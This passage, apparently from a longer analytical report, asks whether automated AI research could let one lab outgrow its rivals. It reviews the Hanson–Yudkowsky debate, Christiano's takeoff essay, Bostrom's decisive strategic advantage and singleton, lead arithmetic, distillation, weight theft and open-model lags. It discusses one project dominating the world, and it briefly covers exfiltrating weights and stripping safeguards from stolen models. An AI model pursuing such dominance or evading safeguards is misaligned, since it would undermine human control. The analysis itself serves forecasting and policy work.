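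This also casts doubt on one figure behind the estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, the assumption that research makes training three times as efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency can grow without any new ideas. A series of ever larger Transformers of one modern type gets about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If part of the yearly tripling comes from larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would get less from its research than the estimate assumed.

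The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends on extending a line far beyond their data. A small error in the line's slope would change the result a lot, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results. They relied on other studies for the effect of better training data, and their analysis stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

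Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large runs, but suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because that is what they were planning. The laboratories had little reason to look for methods that got more out of a fixed amount of compute, though academic researchers with few chips already do some of this work. A laboratory that couldn't expand would look for such methods, and AI researchers could do the same. Evidence from a decade of expansion may therefore overstate how much a shortage of chips would slow AI researchers, but nobody knows by how much.

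### Getting more from each experiment

A laboratory short of chips can try to learn from smaller runs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, though, a one-off gain from doing so doesn't change the elasticity. If Norrland could shrink every trial to a thousandth of its present size, it could run a thousand times as many, but it would then need more chips to run any more. Its AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones to escape the limit.

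Such predictions can go badly wrong. The 2020 rule for dividing compute was an extrapolation, and later work found it was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. The rule wasted little compute at the scales its inventors had tested, but it would have wasted more as models got larger. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many laboratories followed it.

Better judgement about what to test would help too. If one idea in 20 succeeds and Norrland's models learn to discard half of the failures before anyone runs them, the same chips will yield nearly twice as many improvements. With perfect judgement, every trial would succeed and the chips would yield 20 times the original number, but better selection could then add nothing more. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' two case studies fell short in their judgement.

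In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson emphasise that more efficient code could ease the compute limit. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so AI systems could keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. This has begun at OpenAI, which in July 2026 credited GPT-5.6 Sol with autonomously achieving several gains in the efficiency of the company's running models.

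How much this helps depends again on the size of a useful experiment. If Norrland makes its code twice as efficient and keeps its experiments the same size, it can run twice as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same saving also makes the main training run more powerful. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that run, Norrland can run no more of them than before.

### Where the research chips go

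Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that final training runs took only a tenth of it. The rest went to trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch made its own estimate of the cost of the final runs.

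Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These are shares of spending, not of calculations performed, and chips stand idle more often during experiments, when researchers are fixing errors or waiting to start the next run.

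Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments and other exploratory work cost about nine times as much as its final runs. That looks very different from the one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, mostly because the labels differ. OpenAI's reported "training" spending apparently included much experimentation, and nobody outside the company knows how it decides what counts as training.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories consider them worth the money, but it doesn't reveal the elasticity. A laboratory might spend this much because nothing can replace an experiment, or because buying chips is a cheaper way to make progress than hiring more researchers.

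Since 2024, running AI for internal coding has become a third use competing for the same chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that this use's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. A rise from 0.05% to 5%, for example, would leave 95% of research compute for other work. The increase suggests that OpenAI found AI labour more valuable than other uses of those chips, which would be odd if extra labour were useless without extra experiments. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI labour grew another hundredfold.

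The leading laboratories keep expanding their supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Even if labour and experiments were perfect complements, research effort could grow as fast as experimental capacity. Progress could then still be rapid under a compute limit, at a pace set by how fast the laboratory could buy or rent machines.

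That growth may help explain why METR found no strong evidence that a compute shortage would soon halt Anthropic's progress. A company whose compute spending quadruples each year might well avoid such a halt even if the elasticity were near zero, so the finding doesn't show how Anthropic would fare with a fixed number of chips.

Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for that judgement because Anthropic redacted it, and they faced a similar problem earlier in the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, drew on unpublished results from the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had also seen a version of an Anthropic report with five passages missing from the public version.

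Cunningham and colleagues think laboratories could feasibly publish some of the missing numbers, including how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research. With a few years of those figures, Whitfill and Wu's calculation could use real data instead of a fixed ratio. The figures would also show whether laboratories that add AI researchers then buy them more compute for experiments, as they would have to if AI researchers and experimental compute were strong complements.

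## Whether one project could outgrow all the others

However fast Norrland progresses, it pulls away only if its competitors don't speed up as much. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for several weeks in late 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to go from unremarkable to far more capable than anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours, an event they called "foom". Most of his critics thought this was too fast, but Hanson objected mainly to the idea that it would happen in one place.

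Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition in the coming century that would last several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times as fast. But he expected many firms and machines to share in that growth by trading with and copying each other, as people had after the inventions of farming and industry.

### A few insights or a mass of detail

Yudkowsky believed that intelligence depends mostly on a few deep insights, and he drew much of his evidence from evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as you'd expect in a primate of our size, yet people can do things that no number of chimpanzees could. Natural selection produced that brain by blind trial and error, and the later steps took no longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky inferred that the search for better minds doesn't run into diminishing returns below the human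 level. He saw no reason to expect diminishing returns just above that level either, because human thinking has so many obvious faults to correct.

He also expected an improving system to use its gains to improve itself further. People have always improved their tools and knowledge using brains that stayed the same, whereas an AI could redesign the system that does the improving. He compared this to an investor who uses the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, and so receives a growing sum each year instead of a fixed one. Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would almost certainly either fizzle out or explode, because steady progress at a pace comfortable for humans would need an unlikely balance between the two. (Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration defines the dividing line in terms that a laboratory could measure.) To support his timescale of weeks, he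 pointed out that one processor can carry out about $10^{15}$ sequential operations in a week. He later added that his argument would hold just as well if the rise took two years.

Hanson doubted that a few insights could do so much. He separated a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least replaceable features, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill that developers can add one at a time. He thought ability came mostly from content. In a 2010 post, he compared a mind to a city. New York's organisation makes it very valuable, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that makes all others obsolete. Cities work because people have got thousands of details right, and those details depend on each other too closely for anyone to redesign the whole at once.

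Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold. Hanson said this was nowhere near enough, because an AI that began weaker than one person and ended up stronger than the whole world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected programmers to spend some years getting the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to invent advanced nanotechnology, which would supply the rest of the growth. Twenty doublings would reach the top of his range, so a good part of this disagreement was about nanotechnology rather than minds.

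Hanson's better objection was that seeing a fault is much easier than fixing it. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Evolution may well have left room for large improvements in the design of minds, but we can't infer from that how quickly a researcher or an AI would find them.

### The firm that kept its tools to itself

Hanson opened the debate with a thought experiment about an imaginary firm called UberTool. Some tools help make other tools, and sometimes a set of tools can improve each other. UberTool has found such a set and plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the important advances for its own developers, and it will stay closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they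 were investors. Even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, so he asked what would persuade them that the firm had even that.

He found little support in history for the idea that one project could outgrow all the others. Mutual improvement is common, but it usually stops quickly, and he counted at most three cases in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

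The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the research group of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart argued in 1962 that computers would let people build tools that helped them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Hanson suggested in *Friendly Teams* that this was an ideal case for an UberTool takeover, since the team understood the most powerful invention of the century long before others did. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

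Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, or that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped him much. A useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. A firm that keeps its best tools to itself cuts itself off from that community, so UberTool would be trying to outgrow the rest of the world with only its own staff to find flaws in its tools.

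One failed project isn't enough to settle the argument, especially one that ended partly for lack of money. Yudkowsky also argued that it failed because Engelbart's tools could improve his team's documents and meetings but not their brains, so the improvements did little to help the team make further ones. He thought UberTool would be worth taking seriously only if its invention were on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and he considered even farming too small an advance.

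Hanson's reasoning is less secure for an AI company than for Engelbart, because an AI company's tools can also be its users. If Norrland ran a hundred thousand copies of its newest model on its own research, the copies might find many of the small faults that a community of customers would have found. But the copies would tend to miss the same faults as each other, and they wouldn't expose Norrland to the problems of a hospital or a shipping firm. Norrland would also need revenue to pay for the chips, and that would be hard to earn if it let nobody outside the company use the model.

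Anthropic already uses a milder form of the UberTool plan. It sells its models instead of keeping them private, but its staff have had more capable ones to work with some months before the public did.

### What one project could take from another

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wider if competitors start with very different resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrower if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

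Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which factors would matter most for AI. Hanson noted that the earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, while the winners in farming and industry gained much smaller leads. He thought this was mainly because knowledge leaked, since a farmer could watch his neighbour and a factory owner could hire a competitor's engineer. Yudkowsky didn't think AI systems would be able to learn from each other in this way.

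In 2008 almost every AI project used a different design. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers building a new system couldn't buy ready-made knowledge and add it, so they usually had the system learn everything again from data. Even if two AIs had the same code, the ideas each formed on its own after first seeing an apple would in effect be in different languages. Improvements to the code would be just as hard to trade, because a change that helped one design might be meaningless in another. An AI would therefore find it far easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement, and would keep the gains itself.

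Hanson thought this mistook a young technology for a finished one. New technologies usually appear in many forms (some early cars ran on steam) before developers settle on one that later seems obvious. Once AI developers had settled on common designs, they could share parts, and anyone who insisted on starting from scratch would fall behind those who shared.

### What happened after 2008

Hanson was largely right on this point. Most leading models now use the Transformer design, so a better way to train or run one company's model has a good chance of working on another's. Researchers can attach a language model to a separately trained vision model, and can even merge two models by averaging their weights if both were trained from the same original model. As Yudkowsky would have expected, they still can't simply copy what one language model has learned into another that was trained separately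 from the start, and it's easier to train one on the other's outputs. But this limit matters less than Yudkowsky thought, because developers can move methods, data and staff between companies.

Yudkowsky was most wrong about hardware. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability if somebody knew how to write it. A small group with the right insight would then have needed very little money. Hanson said in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. The next year a neural network called AlexNet easily won a leading image-recognition contest, largely because its makers trained it on graphics chips. Spending on compute has since risen far beyond what a small group can afford. Yudkowsky has suggested that the need for so much compute reflects the limits of today's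 researchers, not of computer science, which may be true but doesn't make his forecast right.

Expensive training only partly supports Hanson's view. It makes an unnoticed project in a basement much less likely to win, but it also increases the difference in resources between competitors, the first item on his list. A field that only a few companies can afford to enter doesn't fit well with his picture of broadly shared growth.

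Both men misjudged how AI would acquire its knowledge. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky called it hopeless, and he was right, since today's leading systems don't build on it. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into a well-chosen mathematical design, which fairly describes how developers now train language models. But he had told Yudkowsky that any AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content, and the training data consist largely of what people have written. Yudkowsky firmly opposed neural networks and expected a well-designed mind to need so little data that a small group of programmers could teach it at first.

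The systems came out closer to his picture in how general they are. He summarised Hanson's forecast, with a warning that he might have misunderstood it, as a large population of specialised AIs, none of them more capable overall than a person. He compared this to an economy that could make toasters but nothing else. He argued that a system would need abilities that also let it learn many other jobs to do something like biological research at a human level. The general models that developers now use for law, medicine and programming fit this argument better than a population of specialists.

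The evidence about insights supports each of them on a different part of the question. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute account for most of the measured gain in training efficiency up to 2023, which suggests that a few ideas can matter enormously. But even an insight as deep as Yudkowsky hoped for can fail to give its discoverer a lasting lead. Researchers at Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

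Several companies now have models of similar ability, and none has left the others behind. This seems to support Hanson, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's central forecast that the runaway would begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, after years of progress driven by people. That moment may still be ahead, since METR found that AI at Anthropic still mainly assists the researchers.

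Yudkowsky thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI understanding its own workings, and he said in advance that this would count against his view "to some degree". Something close to this has happened. He also said such an AI shouldn't be able to keep improving smoothly past the level of a very clever human without setting off an intelligence explosion. If models reach that level in all areas and progress stays smooth, his theory will have failed a test he set for it.

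### Help before mastery

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a different reason to doubt a sudden local runaway, one that doesn't depend on whether insights or content matter more. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse, and before that one that is useful. Because research is valuable, people will put the useful one to work. By the time the superb one arrives, the world will already be changing faster because of its predecessors, and rivals will have had earlier systems of their own.

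Suppose Norrland builds a model that makes research ten times as fast. If no one else has such a model, Norrland gains nine years on them every year. If its competitors already have models that make their research eight times as fast, Norrland is only 25% faster than they are. Even a "slow" takeoff, as Christiano defined it, would be far faster than any economic growth in history, because the world economy would double in some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

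The same reasoning failed for humans, who surpassed chimpanzees in a short span of evolutionary time. Christiano's explanation was that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for producing technology, so the abilities that make science possible had little chance to improve gradually until they suddenly became useful. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start, so he expected them to get partial versions first.

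Ngo came to doubt the comparison for a related reason. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, he said he had once found it fairly compelling to reason from humanity's sudden rise to AI's. After looking more closely, he thought that a sharp shift in culture had caused part of humanity's rise, and that no such shift would happen in AI training. A model trained on much of the internet has access to human culture from the beginning, so it can't gain later from discovering it.

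Yudkowsky had given part of a reply in 2008, when he argued that an underlying process can change smoothly and still cross a threshold that transforms the result. His example was a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones, a thousand neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.0006, they grow to about 400,000. Partial versions of a self-improving AI might likewise exist for years and achieve little until a slightly better one crossed the threshold. When he debated Christiano's essay with him in 2021, Yudkowsky added that regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI from visibly changing the economy before a much stronger system appeared.

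The reactor analogy explains why growth could be sudden better than why it would be confined to one project. If four companies are all improving their AI systems and are just below the threshold for self-sustaining improvement, the first to cross it may be only months ahead of the fourth. Even if growth starts suddenly, the first company gains a large lead only if its system improves greatly before the others cross the threshold.

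So far, AI has begun helping with research before mastering it, as Christiano expected. It was already speeding up Anthropic's work while people still led most of it. But Christiano did worse in a small public wager with Yudkowsky in 2022 on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He gave it less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score, sooner than Christiano's sense of steady progress suggested. The two companies announced their results within days of each other, which strongly illustrates Hanson's side.

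### Finishing before the others start

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom approached the question by comparing how long AI would take to rise from about human level to far above it with the usual lag between one project and the next. He thought the lag in past races for important technologies had typically been between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did.

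If Norrland's fast phase takes three weeks and its nearest competitor is four months behind, Norrland will finish about three months before the competitor begins. If the phase takes ten years, the competitor will begin when Norrland is about 3% of the way through, and several others will probably join before the end. Bostrom therefore expected a rise lasting hours or days to produce a single winner and one lasting decades to produce many contenders. If the rise took months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

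Most current forecasts fall in the uncertain middle. Suppose the fast phase takes six months and Norrland's capability, on some scale, doubles every month. It ends up 64 times as capable as when it started. A competitor that began four months later has doubled only twice, so it is at 4 times the same starting level. Norrland is then 16 times as capable as the competitor, even though both have followed the same path and the lag is still four months.

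A project that finished far enough ahead might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If it used that advantage, it could become a singleton. Yudkowsky explained Bostrom's term as a world order with a single decision-making entity at the highest level. One AI with technology that nobody else had would qualify, and so would a federal world government. He insisted that a technology could only create the option, and that whether the holder used it and whether the result would be good or bad were separate questions.

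Yudkowsky also considered whether projects could prevent this by sharing their work. In a smooth field, he said, nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps secrets. He classed nanotechnology as a steep field, where secrecy lets the leader's gains compound until it dominates, but sharing keeps the projects close together. He thought AI was a field with cliffs, where the projects may share everything up to a certain day, and then one more discovery lets whoever makes it leave the rest behind. A member of a sharing agreement could also withdraw, keep its own results private and go on reading everybody else's.

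Hanson replied that any technology looks like a winner-take-all race if people expect others to treat it as one. He thought that calling AI different from every earlier technology required a very strong argument, and he hadn't heard one. He added that if a project's runaway growth took two years and outsiders noticed after one, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy the project. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years would be hard but not unprecedented. A leading project now needs very large data centres, so rivals would probably know it existed, though they might not know how well it was going.

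In his comparison, Bostrom treats the lag as fixed by history, but a fast phase could change it. AI that speeds up Norrland's research might help only Norrland, or it might also help its competitors catch up sooner.

### The arithmetic of a lead

By Epoch AI's measure, the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, a follower four months behind trails by 5 points.

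Suppose Norrland now finds a way to double its pace to 30 points a year. Its competitor copies the method four months later, as it has copied everything else. During those four months Norrland gains 10 points and the competitor only 5, so the gap widens from 5 points to 10. After that, both move at 30 points a year and the gap stays at 10. The competitor is still four months behind, but each company now makes twice as much progress in four months as it did before.

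If Norrland doubles its pace and the competitor does not, Norrland's lead grows by 15 points a year. It reaches 20 points after one year and 35 after two, and keeps growing without limit. The competitor also falls further behind in time. After one year it reaches a level that Norrland passed eight months earlier, and after two years it is fourteen months behind.

The cases differ only in how long the competitor takes to copy the higher speed. If *v* is the old pace, *v′* the new one, *ℓ* the original lag and *D* the time that the competitor needs to match the new pace, the gap settles at

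$$v\,\ell + (v' - v)\,D$$

With speeds in points per year and times in years, this gives:

| When the competitor doubles its pace | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day as Norrland | Stays at 5 | Shrinks to 2 months |
| 4 months later | Settles at 10 | Stays at 4 months |
| 12 months later | Settles at 20 | Settles at 8 months |
| Never | Grows by 15 every year | Grows by 6 months every year |

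When everyone speeds up at once, the followers trail the leader by less time. This would happen if the extra speed came from a model that anyone could rent, because the competitor's researchers could start using it on the same day as Norrland's customers.

Twenty points is also the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A company that had GPT-5 while everyone else had only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have won many customers, but it's hard to see how it could have dominated the world. The same gap might matter much more at a higher level, if it separated a system that could run a research programme from one that couldn't. We can't tell from the index, because nobody knows how much difference a point will make at that level.

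A single doubling is also the easy case for the competitor. If Norrland's pace doubles again to 60 points a year, and then to 120, a competitor that copies everything but always stays four months behind will trail by 20 points and then by 40. To keep the gap at 5 points, it would have to halve its lag each time the pace doubled. So if the acceleration lasts, even a competitor that copies everything can fall far behind in capability. This is the strongest surviving part of Yudkowsky's case after the past eighteen years, and it doesn't require a secret project or a brilliant insight.

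METR's work at Anthropic gives early but unclear evidence about whether other developers are keeping pace. The estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, which at face value suggests that competitors have sped up less. But METR offers other explanations, and a competitor four months behind would look the same for a while as one that will never catch up.

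Norrland could outgrow everyone only if its competitors were slow to copy both its models and its speed. They could read its published methods, hire its engineers and rent whatever it sold. But they couldn't rent a model it kept for its own researchers, and they would need their own chips to run an equivalent. McCandlish hoped to prevent this kind of copying by keeping the details of Anthropic's acceleration secret.

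## How improvements reach rivals

A competitor trying to catch up with Norrland might get hold of an idea, a large sample of its model's outputs, or the model's weights. Ideas leak most easily, but a competitor that has only an idea must still do most of the work. Norrland guards the weights most closely because they would save a competitor the most work.

### Ideas that leave the laboratory

Publication is the most open route. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and DeepSeek has since published methods including one that cuts the memory a model needs while running and another that reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning. A rival still has to implement a published method and test whether it works at the scale of its own models. Leaving out details slows rivals down but often doesn't stop them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on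 whether companies with little compute can compete, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

People who change employers take more knowledge with them than a paper contains, because they also know what failed. A researcher who watched Norrland waste two months on a bad idea can save her next employer the same two months. Some researchers move from leaders to followers, including those who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI. Others move from poorer laboratories to richer ones, which can pay more. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, around twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for lower prices in China. According to Brinsa, one researcher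 told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in Anthropic's speedup. A leader may therefore gain more than it loses when people move.

Sometimes a competitor learns only that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first ran one in 1954. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model. According to the same post, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 may have come sooner partly because reasoning came mostly from post-training, so DeepSeek could start from a model it already had.

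A follower can match a leader's test scores well before it can take the leader's customers. R1 is an example. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. The paper contrasts R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026 that can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

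Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a roughly tenfold shortage of compute, which many Chinese companies face. Even if a competitor understood Norrland's new method on the day of release, it would still have to train a model using that method. If training took three months, Norrland would have that time to move further ahead.

### What a public model gives away

In distillation, the competitor writes a large number of prompts, sends them to Norrland's model and trains its own model on the answers. No weights change hands. The competitor's model learns to answer as Norrland's does, and if the answers include worked reasoning, it can learn to imitate that too. (In the older and stricter sense of the word, the student model also learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to words it didn't choose.)

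Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company reach similar broad ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

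The student also has to be large enough. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the version with 7 billion weights scored 92.8%, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1% against R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A company that tested only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

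A case from 2026 suggests that a model's filters can also limit what rivals copy from it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. British and American government testers then found that K3 was weak at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone distilling its models would have collected few answers to them.

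The result fits the accusation but is weak evidence for it, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the accusation didn't concern, did even worse, at 24.4%. If The Decoder's explanation is right, though, an owner can sell most of a model's abilities and still keep one from imitators, but only by withholding it from honest customers too.

### Theft and open release

A thief would have Norrland's whole model as soon as the weights finished copying. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to copy. If Norrland capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, and someone might notice it before it finished. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers, and copies were circulating online within about two weeks.

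A thief with enough chips could train the stolen model further and remove its safeguards, but wouldn't have the people building Norrland's next version. The thief would match Norrland at first, then fall behind unless it could improve the model as fast as Norrland did.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can legally download the same file, and the developer can't take it back. Companies often change their minds about whether to do this. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that open AI was the way forward, yet Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Baidu moved from closed to open with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends partly on which companies choose to release their weights. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped doing so, open models would soon seem to fall far behind, even if the three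 companies kept up with their closed rivals as well as before.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the old leader in at least 5% of the recalculations.

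That rule can count an open model as level with a leading model even when its score is lower. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, but the margins of error are wide enough that it might still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap also fits the six-month figure better, since the leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year and would take a little over six months to gain 8.

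Both figures give the time since the leader was where the follower is now, which can differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 considers this distinction easy to miss. A follower that is 8 points behind and gains 10 points a year needs almost ten months to reach the leader's present level, even if the leader passed the follower's current score only four months ago.

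The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability alone. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the network attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

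Open models had been six to ten months behind in AISI's unpublished tests from 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. However, GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models released in February. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed, followed in April with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI says its result can't be used to predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of cyber ability. The two organisations used different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap had widened again.

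Epoch AI reports that every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

The American leaders are much closer to each other. By the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, first place changed hands between OpenAI and Google four times in under four months. Google took it from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI regained it 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Google went back in front in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then lost the lead to GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. Three of those leads were about a point or less, well within the margin of error, so the exact order is doubtful, but it's clear that neither company was far ahead.

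### What the lags leave out

The public tests behind the ECI may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month gap would be closer to eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap. The people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and an open model may perform worse there than on its developer's own servers.

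A lag can also look short because the follower has matched a model that was no longer the best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to match its score of 51. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Outsiders can miss part of a company's lead because they can't test its unreleased models. Suppose Norrland's staff get each new model three months before its customers do. A competitor four months behind the public version is then seven months behind the version Norrland's staff use. METR's estimate of a doubled pace depended partly on Anthropic models that weren't public. Brinsa describes how METR put these on the same timeline as the others by using the day most employees got access.

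### What it costs to catch up

A follower can usually match a leader's older model with less compute than the leader used, because algorithms and data have improved in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of this efficiency gain that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold per year. At those rates, matching a model two years after its release would take between about a sixth and a hundredth of its training compute.

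Individual cases vary even more. These pairs come from the same Epoch AI data, which include estimates of training compute for some models:

| Older model and its ECI | Later open model and its ECI | Time between them | How many times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.0) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133.1) | 21 months | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (142.0) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 3 months | 8 |
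| Grok 4, July 2025 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148.2) | Almost 7 months | 86 |

These comparisons don't give reliable yearly rates. General progress in algorithms can't plausibly have cut the compute needed eightfold in three months, so the gap in the second pair must mostly reflect differences between Anthropic and DeepSeek, or errors in the estimates. Some of the reduction may also come from distillation, since the student's total doesn't include the compute that went into the teacher. In the first pair, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4, so a model that only matched GPT-4 would have needed even less compute. The figure for Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks that model was probably inefficient for its size.

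Running an old capability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less. These efficiency gains don't close the gap by themselves, because the leader can use most of them too. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a company with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage. Epoch AI therefore considers distillation the follower's best option, since it helps the follower much more than the leader.

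### Holding on to a lead

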